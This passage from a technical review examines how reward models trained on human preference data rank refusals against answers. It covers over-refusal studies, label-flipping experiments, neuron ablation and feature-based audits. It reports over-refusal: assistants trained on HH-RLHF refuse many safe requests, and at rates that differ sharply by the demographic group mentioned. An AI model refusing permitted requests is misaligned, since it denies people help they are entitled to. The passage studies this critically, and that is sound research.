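| Unhelpful | Fails to understand, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

Only about one preferred response in eight is what a developer would want an assistant to write. In the harmful category, the worker had to choose between two bad responses, so the label records which was worse but doesn't show how the worker would rank a proper refusal. The unhelpful category could train a reward model to score confused replies to harmful requests highly.

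Some of the requests were harmless. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. The dataset has no label for severity, so pairs of responses to these requests count as much in training as pairs about violent crime.

The researchers annotated the responses themselves, and only one person read each conversation. Another team might distinguish confused replies from polite refusals differently. But even if a quarter of the responses labeled unhelpful were acceptable, the acceptable share would rise only to about 23 percent.

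The audit seems to conflict with the WIMHF results. Chehbouni and colleagues found that unhelpful replies are often the preferred ones, while WIMHF found that deflecting lowers a response's win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points. Both can be true, because WIMHF analysed the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together. About 73 percent of the dataset is helpfulness pairs. Suppose deflecting costs 25 points there and gains 16 points in the harmlessness pairs. If it is equally common in both parts, the average is

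$$0.73 \times (-25) + 0.27 \times 16 \approx -14.$$

In this invented example, labelers follow a rule that depends on the request, and the rule isn't visible in the single average. An auditor should therefore run the regression separately on each part of the dataset.

WIMHF is also less informative about HH-RLHF than about LMArena. Movva and colleagues compared how well its features and a trained reward model predict the labels, using AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The features achieved 93 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF.

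One possible reason is that WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompts. Adding the prompts did not improve its predictions, but that test used a linear model, which may not capture that harm matters more for some requests than for others.

### Does HH-RLHF teach over-refusal?

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained assistants on different parts of HH-RLHF. They chose three older language models without extensive safety training, so that any refusals would probably come from this data. They trained each one with DPO on the helpfulness pairs alone, on the full dataset, and on the dataset minus pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table gives the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each assistant refused, then the percentage of unsafe ones.

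| Starting model | Helpfulness pairs only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

Adding the harmlessness pairs taught all three assistants to refuse, but not to distinguish well between safe and unsafe requests. The sensitivity d′, calculated from these percentages, is between 0.7 and 1.0 for the assistants trained on the full dataset. Small, old models may have had trouble telling the requests apart regardless of their training data.

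The test also counted some confused replies as refusals, because it searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry". GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20 percent of its responses after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1 percent after training on the helpfulness pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues saw replies in which the assistant apologised for not understanding the question, and they think the unhelpful responses in the harmlessness data probably caused them.

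Refusal rates for safe requests varied widely with the demographic group mentioned. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 percent of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 percent of those with "hispanic", but only 30 percent of those with "young" and 20 percent of those with "older". Since every term was inserted into the same prompts, the rest of the wording can't explain the gap.

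An assistant could learn to associate some groups with requests to refuse because of how often each group appears in each type of prompt. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. Consistent with this explanation, removing the prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every group.

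However, it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts. GPT-2's d′ stayed at about 0.7, so the assistant refused less often overall but was no better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. To show that the identity terms themselves caused the over-refusal, researchers would need to compare this assistant with one trained after removing the same number of other pairs from each part of the dataset.

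These experiments measured what the assistants wrote. Chehbouni and colleagues did not compare the implicit rewards of refusals and answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about a reward model trained on the same pairs.

### Recovering rules in words

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach. It looks for a constitution, a short list of principles such as "select the more polite output", that lets a language model reproduce the labels as accurately as possible. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices. The method then merges similar principles, tests each against the labels, and keeps those that predict more choices correctly than incorrectly.

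The method can recover rules that a language model would not normally follow. One test used 30 pairs built so that the label always favoured the false, useless or impolite response. GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced none of these labels without a constitution and 84 percent with one. The 84 percent figure comes from the same pairs that produced the constitution, so it shows that the method can describe existing data but leaves open whether the description would hold for new pairs.

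Findeis and colleagues analysed the two parts of HH-RLHF separately, using 100 pairs from each to generate constitutions and 1,000 others to test them. Every harmlessness constitution included principles against promoting illegal acts, while the helpfulness constitutions often favoured a helpful tone and engagement with the user. Each type of constitution predicted labels in its own part better than a language model without a constitution did, but it didn't transfer well to the other part. The two parts therefore contain different rules, which an analysis of the whole dataset could hide.

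The method also found less tolerance for caution on Chatbot Arena than in PRISM. Responses that emphasised neutrality over providing information won 40.8 percent of the time on Chatbot Arena and 58.0 percent in PRISM. The Chatbot Arena result is a win-rate difference of −18 points, close to the −21 points that WIMHF found for cautious framing on LMArena, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Findeis and colleagues did not hold length constant.

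Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features from each dataset. Of the 50 features per method, 43 from WIMHF significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI tended to be broader, such as a preference for creativity and clarity, and none captured the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena. An auditor who used only that method could have missed this preference, the most important fact about refusals in the data.

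Findeis and colleagues stress that very different constitutions can reproduce the same labels equally well. A principle that predicts labelers' choices may therefore not be the reason for them. The same applies to WIMHF's features.

### Did the reward model learn the same feature?

Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs only the answer has a bulleted list, and that labelers usually choose the answer over the refusal. One reward model learns to score refusals lower, and another learns to score lists higher. Both rank those 90 pairs the same way and fit the labels well, but they rank a pair differently when only the refusal has a list. The preference data has the same features in either case, so the auditor has to test the reward model itself to find out which rule it learned.

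Movva and colleagues also trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the LMArena votes, then flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained it again. Since voters had nearly always chosen the unsafe response in such pairs, the new labels mostly favoured the refusal.

They measured safety with the safety section of RewardBench 2, where the right response is always the refusal. With the original labels, the reward model was right on 8.9 percent of prompts, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, so it tended to rank refusals below the other responses. With 1,000 flipped labels, it was right on 46.2 percent. The reported safety gain of 37 percent is the difference in percentage points. Accuracy on the other sections, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

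The experiment is good evidence that a small number of labels can change how a reward model ranks refusals. The two LMArena releases held about 240,000 votes before filtering. Accuracy also rose as the researchers flipped more labels, which makes a chance result less likely. But the error bars reflect only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs.

RewardBench 2's safety section can't detect over-refusal, and the tests of mathematics and instruction following might not either, so the results do not show that the reward model became better balanced. Some of the 37 points could come from the model scoring refusals of any kind higher.

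The experiment also does not establish why the original model ranked refusals low. Flipping a label turns a comparison that the refusal lost into one that it won, which could raise the refusal's score even if the original problem was a preference for formatting. Flipping also reverses the preference on every other difference between the two responses, including their tone and any sexual content.

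A fuller experiment would train reward models from the same starting model on four versions of the data, with several runs for each: the original votes, the votes with the 1,000 labels flipped, the votes with those pairs deleted, and the votes with 1,000 random labels flipped. Researchers would then measure how much higher or lower each model scores refusals than answers of matching style, on both should-refuse and should-comply prompts. If the votes against refusals caused the low ranking, deleting them should raise the refusal's relative score on should-refuse prompts, even without new votes for refusing. If flipping the 1,000 labels raises that score just as much on should-comply prompts, the reward model has learned to favour refusing in general.

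## Can a priority trained in on purpose be recovered from the model's choices and neurons?

An auditor can test audit methods on reward models whose training objective is known. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, then examined their choices and their neurons. The models' choices show the trained priority clearly, but the neurons give weaker evidence because switching off the selected ones left several models choosing almost at random.

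### What the choices reveal

The researchers started with three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a newer family of small language models. From each, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness pairs and one on both. They did each run with three random seeds, producing 54 reward models. The starting models were pretrained but had not been trained as assistants, so any preference the reward models show for refusing or answering should come mainly from the preference data.

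The table gives the average scores on XSTest. The last three columns are calculated from these averages and do not appear in the paper. As before, d′ measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, and a negative c means it leans toward refusal.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should respond | Average of the two | Sensitivity d′ | Leaning c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness pairs | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
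| Helpfulness pairs | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51 | 0.2 | +1.3 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

Both kinds of specialist showed the bias their training data should produce, for all six starting models. The harmlessness models preferred the refusal for at least 91 percent of the harmless requests, and the helpfulness models preferred the answer for at least 85 percent of the harmful ones. An auditor who knew nothing about the training could have identified each specialist from these two scores.

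The same test on RM-Bench, which uses different responses, gives nearly the same leanings: −1.6, +1.4 and −0.4.

The result for the mixed models depends more on the choice of harmful prompts. These models were right on only 31.2 percent of the Do-Not-Answer pairs. If these pairs replace XSTest's harmful prompts, c changes from −0.4 to +0.4 and d′ falls to about −0.1. The same models then seem to lean toward answering and to be unable to recognise a harmful request. Knowing the training data does not remove this dependence on the choice of prompts, which also affected Starling's scores on RewardBench.

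### Does training on both values make a reward model worse?

On XSTest, only the mixed models tell harmful requests from harmless ones reasonably well, although Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often underperform the specialists and attribute this to interference between the two objectives. The harmlessness specialists score higher than the mixed models on harmful requests, and the helpfulness specialists score higher on harmless ones, but each specialist does so by making nearly the same choice every time. Its average over the two subsets is close to the 50 percent that a model would get by always refusing or always answering.

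The training data may explain this. Most conversations in the harmlessness data are attempts to provoke harm, so a reward model can learn to favour refusals whether or not the request is harmful. Few requests in the helpfulness data call for a refusal. Training on both gives a model much more incentive to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The mixed models are better at deciding when to refuse, but the paper's average over eight harmlessness tasks doesn't reflect this. Refusing is right in six of the eight tasks, so a model that always preferred the refusal would score 75 percent. The harmlessness specialists average 71 percent and the mixed models 61 percent.

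Accuracy on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF better supports the claim of interference. The researchers tested each specialist on its own part of the data and each mixed model on both parts. If mixing did not lower accuracy, the mixed model should score between the two specialists, but it scored below both for every starting model.

| Starting model | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Mixed |
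|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

As the SmolLM2 models grow, the gap to the weaker specialist shrinks from 5.9 points to 0.6, and the mixed models' d′ on XSTest rises from 0.9 to 1.7 to 2.5. Bai and colleagues also found that the balance between the two kinds of data mattered less in larger models. Much of the interference may therefore come from a lack of capacity. If so, the far larger reward models that developers use could show little of it.

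### What retention measures

To measure how much of the specialists' behaviour survives mixed training, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention. Let C_H, C_S and C_HS be the sets of test items that the helpfulness specialist, the harmlessness specialist and the mixed model get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

On harmlessness tasks, the mixed model solves an average of 62% of the items that at least one specialist solves. On helpfulness tasks, the average is 57%. The researchers interpret these results as limited transfer.

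On XSTest, however, retention provides almost no information beyond accuracy. If one specialist always refuses and the other always answers, one of them is right on every pair, so the denominator includes the whole test and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. The real specialists are close to this extreme. Retention is 0.86 on should-refuse pairs and 0.68 on should-respond pairs, and the mixed models' accuracy is 86 and 64 percent. Neither specialist had the skill of deciding when to answer, so a retention of 0.68 does not mean that the mixed models lost a third of that skill.

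Retention is lowest on tests where the wrong response looks attractive but fails to follow the instruction, such as the adversarial parts of LLMBar. On one of these parts, the harmlessness specialists were right 74 percent of the time, the helpfulness specialists 23 percent and the mixed models 21 percent. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading responses.

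The harmlessness specialists may instead have learned a general preference for responses that look less helpful. They were right on only 18 percent of the easy AlpacaEval pairs, which compare responses from a strong model with those from a much weaker one. Such a preference would explain both this result and the earlier one. It would also fit Bai and colleagues' finding that reward models trained mainly for one value did much worse than chance on the other. If the specialists did learn this preference, low retention on these tests partly reflects the loss of something developers would not want to keep.

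### Finding neurons and switching them off

A neuron in this study is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given text. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons behind each objective in four steps:

1. They averaged every neuron's activation over the kind of data that the reward model had trained on, and selected the most active 10 percent.
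2. They set the selected neurons to zero, which is called ablation, and measured how the model's accuracy changed.
3. They compared the neurons selected in the two specialists, then ablated the shared and unshared ones separately in the mixed model.
4. They copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model, which is called patching, and checked whether the two specialists pushed its accuracy in the same direction.

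The first step selects active neurons, whether or not they represent helpfulness or harmlessness. A neuron that responds to all English text could be selected in every model. The researchers also ablated random neurons and those whose activity had changed most since pretraining, but ablating the most active neurons had the largest effect.

Ablating the selected neurons in the harmlessness specialists lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness specialists, ablation lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude from these effects that the neurons support the objective the model specializes in and inhibit the other.

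The XSTest scores suggest a simpler explanation. Each cell gives the value before and after ablation.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should respond | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness pairs | 98.7 → 71.2 | 5.8 → 32.8 | 0.6 → 0.1 | −1.9 → −0.5 |
| Helpfulness pairs | 11.5 → 27.5 | 91.4 → 70.1 | 0.2 → −0.1 | +1.3 → +0.6 |
| Both | 86.1 → 52.4 | 63.9 → 61.0 | 1.4 → 0.3 | −0.4 → +0.1 |

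Every score moves toward 50 percent, as it would if the models were guessing. Almost any disruption will raise a specialist's score on a task where it starts at 6 percent. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the ablated reward models built on GPT-2 medium and the largest SmolLM2 were right 48 to 53 percent of the time. They had lost nearly all their ability to predict preferences, so their improvement on the opposite objective is weak evidence of inhibition.

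GPT-2 large is the most useful exception. Ablation hardly affected its specialists, and its mixed version still scored 61.1 percent on held-out pairs, down from 64.7. On XSTest, however, the mixed version's leaning moved from −0.5 to 0.0, while d′ fell only from 1.4 to 1.1. In this model, the selected neurons do seem to contribute to the preference for refusing.

The replacement value also affects the results. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with their averages instead of zeros, five of the six harmlessness specialists still scored between 68 and 79 percent on held-out pairs. With zeros, their scores ranged from 52 to 68 percent. The researchers preferred zeros because averages gave much more variable results across the models. But they had selected neurons for their high average activation, so setting these to zero removes that average as well as any information about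 the particular response. Some of the drop in scores may come from pushing the network far outside its normal range.

### Do the two objectives compete for the same neurons?

The neurons selected in the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists overlap by about 50 percent, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. This is well above the 30 percent overlap between random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. But both specialists started from the same pretrained model, and neurons that were highly active before preference training could easily have stayed active in both. A better comparison would be the overlap between each specialist and a reward model trained on something unrelated, such as code quality.

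Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons found in only one specialist lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Because the shared neurons passed the activity threshold in both specialists, they are probably also the most active, so setting them to zero would remove more of the signal. To show that being shared matters, the researchers would need to ablate equally active neurons that are not shared.

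The averages also obscure the most interesting result. The table shows the mixed model's XSTest scores when each group is ablated. The starting scores differ slightly from those above because the paper reports different averages for this experiment.

| Neurons set to zero | Should refuse | Should respond | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 62.3 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Shared | 61.8 | 56.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
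| Only in the harmlessness specialist | 82.3 | 68.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Only in the helpfulness specialist | 86.5 | 60.7 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

Ablating the shared neurons removes most of the model's ability to tell the requests apart. The model keeps that ability when the harmlessness-only neurons are ablated, but it answers more readily. Its accuracy falls on all six tasks where refusing is right and rises on both tasks where answering is right, so the average barely changes. An auditor looking for neurons that affect the priority rule would hope to see this pattern. However, the effect is small, and the paper does not report the same ablation with an equal number of random neurons.

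Patching tests whether the shared neurons mean the same thing in both specialists. Each task scores +1 if activations patched in from the two specialists change the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they change it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither has an effect. The table gives the average scores.

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
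| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, as a control for the shared neurons | +0.38 | +0.09 |

A score of −0.50 would mean that the two patches pushed in opposite directions three times out of four, if both always had some effect. That is good evidence of conflict on harmlessness tasks, particularly since random neurons gave a positive score. Tanwar and Atanasova go further and conclude that alignment tension arises because the objectives compete over the same neurons.

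The score of −0.04 weakens that conclusion. On helpfulness tasks, the two specialists pushed in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions, although their own scores on some of these tasks were far apart. The shared neurons may therefore contain conflicting information about refusing but not about helpfulness in general. The mixed models also average only about one point less than the helpfulness specialists on these tasks, so there is little tension to explain. The measure ignores the size of each change, so a shift of a tenth of a point counts as much as a shift of 30 points.

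### What small models and one dataset leave open

The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters. Model size greatly affected both how much mixed training reduced performance and how well the models could separate requests. The neuron results varied from model to model, so there is little reason to expect the same neurons, or the same degree of conflict, in a large reward model built on an assistant that already has safety training.

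HH-RLHF also makes harmlessness hard to isolate. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred responses in its harmlessness part are confused or unhelpful, so a specialist trained on these pairs may have learned to favour unhelpful replies as much as safe ones. Data with separate labels for help and harm, such as BeaverTails, would make it easier to tell these preferences apart.

The study has only three training mixtures, so it can show whether an audit recovers the direction of a priority, but not whether it recovers the strength. Researchers could test this by training a series of models with increasing weight on the harmlessness pairs and checking whether the measured leaning toward harmlessness increases with that weight.

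### Why finding a harm feature does not give its weight

Many researchers now look for patterns of activity across many neurons, called features, rather than studying single neurons. A reward model may well have a feature that responds to harmful content. To learn the priority rule, an auditor also needs to know how much that feature changes the score compared with features for helpfulness.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, sets out the calculation. A classifier reward model computes its score as w·h + b, where h is the vector of activity at the end of the network and w is the weight vector of the final layer. A sparse autoencoder approximates h as a sum of feature directions d_i, each multiplied by its activation f_i. The margin between answer A and refusal B is then

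$$r(A) - r(B) \approx \sum_i \big(f_i(A) - f_i(B)\big)\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

The first factor is the difference in the feature's activation between the two responses, and the second is the weight the score gives that feature. Suppose a harm feature is 5 units more active in the car-theft answer than in the refusal, and a helpfulness feature is 3 units more active. If their weights are −0.4 and +0.5, harm contributes −2.0 and helpfulness +1.5, so the refusal scores half a point higher. If the harm weight is −0.2 and the activations stay the same, the answer scores half a point higher.

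Even the product of the two factors can mislead. Nadaf tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models on about 695 preference pairs each. He calculated how much each attention and feed-forward block contributed to the margin, then swapped the block's activity between the preferred and rejected responses to measure its actual effect. The rank correlation between the calculated contributions and measured effects was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The calculation did not predict which blocks mattered, perhaps because other parts of the network compensate when one changes. Nadaf tested whole blocks instead of features, but later layers can also alter the effect of features in the middle of a network.

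### What other methods find out about harm and help

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, measured only the first factor. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activity three-quarters of the way through each network. For every feature they calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

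where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are its total activations on the chosen and rejected responses and C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating.

GPT-4o described the top feature, 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score is +0.59, which means it was at least roughly four times as active in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones. A feature for harmful content should be more active in the rejected ones. This one may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request. An auditor who relied on the description would probably get the sign of the feature's effect wrong.

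The features are still useful for finding influential training data. Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the 5 percent of pairs with the largest safety differences and retrained the smaller model. Its RewardBench safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its chat score rose slightly. Flipping random pairs had almost no effect on safety. But the lower safety score could mean either that the model became worse at recognising harm or that it just became more willing to answer. They also left helpfulness features to future work, so they have not yet used the method to compare helpfulness with harmlessness.

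Probes test whether a model's internal activity contains particular information. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each reward model and trained one simple classifier to predict from the model's final activity whether a response was harmful, and another to predict whether it was helpful. For the 8-billion-parameter GPM-LLaMA-3.1, the classifiers were right 90.9 percent of the time on harm and 71.1 percent on helpfulness. Each classifier learns its own weights and ignores those that produce the reward, so a model could represent harm perfectly and not use it. The higher accuracy on harm therefore does not show that the model gives harm more weight.

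A low score seems more informative, because a model cannot penalise harm that it does not represent. UltraRM-13B, which leaned strongly toward answering on XSTest, scored 74.5 percent on helpfulness but only 54.5 percent on harm. This could mean that it fails to recognise harm rather than ranking it low. However, a much smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 54.5 percent, so both probes may have predicted the more common label every time. UltraRM also separated XSTest's harmful and harmless requests fairly well, so its probe may have missed information that the model has.

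Huo and colleagues also measure how close a response's internal representation is to the average representations of harmful and harmless examples, and treat closeness as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. A question about making a pipe bomb, for instance, is close to these averages. But the harm examples come from a safety dataset and the helpfulness examples from a general one, so closeness might only reflect which dataset the conversation resembles. The calculation again leaves out the reward weights.

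Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the weights visible by changing the design of the reward model. Their model, SARM, discards the second half of the language model and calculates the reward directly as a weighted sum of feature activations. The 8-billion-parameter Llama they started from gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Two of the published features count against a response and two count in its favour:

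| Feature | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |
| Derogatory and offensive language | −0.000828 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |

The harm and technical features have weights of similar size, but their effects on the score also depend on how strongly each one activates. If an answer activates the harm feature at 10 and the technical feature at 30, they contribute about −0.009 and +0.024, so their net effect is positive. An auditor therefore has to multiply each feature's weight by the typical difference in its activation between refusals and answers, then add up the results for all the features related to each value.

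Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores for the correct refusals in RewardBench 2 rose clearly, while scores for all other responses, taken together, hardly changed, which confirms that the weight controls something related to refusing. The benchmark's safety section contains no harmless requests, so the experiment does not show whether scores for unnecessary refusals would rise as much. SARM requires a developer to train the reward model in this form from the start, so an auditor cannot use SARM to read the weights of an existing reward model.

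For an existing model, the most direct approach is to remove a feature and score the responses again. A 2024 forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, reports doing this on a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. In one pair, removing a feature for saying "I don't know" raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the other response's score unchanged, so the feature had lowered the margin by about 1.2 points. An auditor could remove the harm features and the helpfulness features separately when scoring the same car-theft pair, and compare how much each removal changes the margin. In the post's experiments, however, removing even several of the most influential features often failed to close the gap between two responses, so the auditor might still miss much of what the reward model counts as harm or help.

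## How far do the recovered rules match the written instructions?

In clear cases, reward models tend to rank responses as their labelers' instructions would suggest. There is much less evidence about cases where helpfulness and harmlessness are closely balanced, partly because few written rules settle them.

An auditor can look for a match at three levels:

- In clear cases, the reward model should rank the right response first. If a user announces a theft, for example, a rule that puts harm first clearly favours the refusal over working instructions.
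- As an answer becomes more harmful or less helpful, the ranking should switch from the answer to the refusal at the point the rule sets.
- The ranking should also change under any exceptions in the rule, such as the one for high-stakes domains in OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT.

A reward model can get every clear case right and still start preferring refusals at the wrong level of harm. Suppose labelers should prefer a refusal once an answer's harm reaches 3 on a ten-point scale, but the reward model does so only at 6. The model would still score perfectly on a benchmark whose harmful answers all rate 8 or higher and whose harmless ones rate 0.

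Some written rules don't set a point for switching between favoring helpfulness and favoring harmlessness. OpenAI's published instruction for labeling InstructGPT's training data leaves that point to the labelers' judgment, so a reward model trained on their choices can't contradict the instruction by switching too early or too late.

### InstructGPT: an inference from the assistant

OpenAI has not released InstructGPT's reward model, so outsiders cannot score responses with it. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI also published only excerpts of the labelers' instructions because the full text was very long. The unpublished part may contain exceptions to the rule that helpfulness comes first. OpenAI has both the model and the full instructions, so it could compare them directly.

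Outsiders have to judge the match from how the finished assistant behaved. OpenAI's researchers report that InstructGPT usually followed the user's instruction, even when this could lead to real-world harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction.

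The assistant's harmfulness therefore depended heavily on what the user asked for, as it would if the reward model had learned to put helpfulness first. But this is weak evidence about the reward model, because the assistant could have learned to follow harmful instructions in other ways. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI had trained it to imitate labelers' responses to about 13,000 prompts.

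The training data may also have contained too few conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness for the reward model to learn a clear priority. If the checked prompts were typical, only about 2,300 of the 33,000 training prompts were sensitive, and many of those may not have involved such a conflict.

A better test would give the same harmful requests to the assistant before and after reinforcement learning. If it complied more often afterwards, the reward model would be a more likely cause. This test would still be imperfect, because OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the assistant went into reinforcement learning.

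The same paper gives a more specific example of an instruction that may have reached the reward model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, giving several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. OpenAI's researchers suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may then have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. If so, it learned to reward expressing uncertainty, as the researchers wanted, but not when hedging stops being useful. The researchers did not test this explanation.

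### HH-RLHF: two sets of instructions and no common rule

Scores from reward models trained on HH-RLHF are direct evidence of how the models rank responses, but it is hard to find a written rule to compare them with. Anthropic gave workers separate tasks for the helpfulness and harmlessness data and did not say which takes priority when the two are combined.

Each part can still match its own instructions. The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained only on harmlessness pairs preferred the refusal for nearly all of XSTest's requests, harmful or harmless. That would make for a poor assistant, but it doesn't contradict the written instruction, which was to identify the more harmful response and didn't cover unnecessary refusals.

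The models trained on both parts leaned slightly toward refusing with one set of harmful prompts and toward answering with another. No written rule sets how these models should lean, so neither result is a mismatch. An auditor can only compare them with Bai and colleagues' general aim of an assistant that helps where appropriate and politely refuses harmful requests.

In practice, the proportions of the mixture helped to set the priority. Suppose a certain kind of conversation could belong to either part, and the reward model cannot tell which. Labelers choose the answer 80 percent of the time in the helpfulness data and 20 percent of the time in the harmlessness data. If 73 percent of these pairs come from the helpfulness data, as in the public dataset as a whole, the answer wins

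$$0.73 \times 0.80 + 0.27 \times 0.20 \approx 64\%$$

of the time, and the best-fitting margin favours it by about 0.57. With equal proportions, the margin is 0. With the proportions reversed, the refusal leads by 0.57. The instructions and the labelers' habits are the same in all three cases, so a developer who trains on the dataset as released is also adopting a priority that nobody wrote down.

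### UltraRM: criteria that leave out harm

UltraRM-13B leaned strongly toward answering on XSTest. For its main training data, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Harmlessness was not one of the criteria, so an auditor would expect this preference.

However, the match is loose. UltraRM still scored the refusal higher for about two-thirds of XSTest's harmful requests, so it seems to penalize harm to some extent. GPT-4 may have marked down harmful answers even though the criteria didn't include harm. The penalty may also come from the other preference datasets in UltraRM's training, or from the language model its developers started from.

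The scores are therefore direct evidence of UltraRM's leaning, but that the leaning comes from UltraFeedback's criteria is only inferred. To test this, researchers would have to train two copies of the same starting model, one on UltraFeedback alone and one on UltraFeedback with harmlessness added as a fifth criterion.

### Measuring how people and models settle conflicts

Tests that compare refusals with answers cover only one kind of conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares how labelers and models settle conflicts among 21 principles, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". It uses the legal idea of discretion, the freedom a judge has when principles conflict or do not settle a case.

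The principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to learn principles for AI models from the public. Buyl and colleagues applied them to the test pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF in five steps:

1. GPT-4o judges which of two responses better follows each principle, or finds no clear difference.
2. The researchers sort the pairs into three groups. In the first, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In the second, principles conflict. In the third, no principle favours either response.
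3. Where the principles agree, the researchers count how often a labeler or model chooses the other response. They call this share arbitrariness.
4. Where two principles conflict, they count how often the labeler or model sides with each.
5. They turn these counts into a weight for every principle and compare the resulting orders of priority.

If w_c is the weight of principle c for a given labeler or model, the fifth step chooses the weights so that

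$$P(\text{sides with } c \text{ over } c') \approx \sigma(w_c - w_{c'}).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses. Buyl and colleagues compare two orders of priority by calculating the share of pairs of principles that the orders rank differently. The 21 principles form 210 pairs. Identical orders differ on 0 percent of them, unrelated orders on about 50 percent, and reversed orders on 100 percent.

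The table shows how far each order of priority differs from the one in the labelers' overall preferences.

| Source of the choices | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Labelers' separate helpfulness choices | – | 25.6% |
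| Labelers' separate safety choices | – | 32.1% |

Buyl and colleagues trained the Llama and Mistral reward models on the dataset in question. On HH-RLHF, the Llama model orders about 30 of the 210 pairs differently from the labelers. The most downloaded model for PKU-SafeRLHF differs from them on about 76 pairs, probably partly because its developers also trained it on other data. The standard errors are about 4 to 6 points, so the gap between the Llama and Mistral models could be due to chance.

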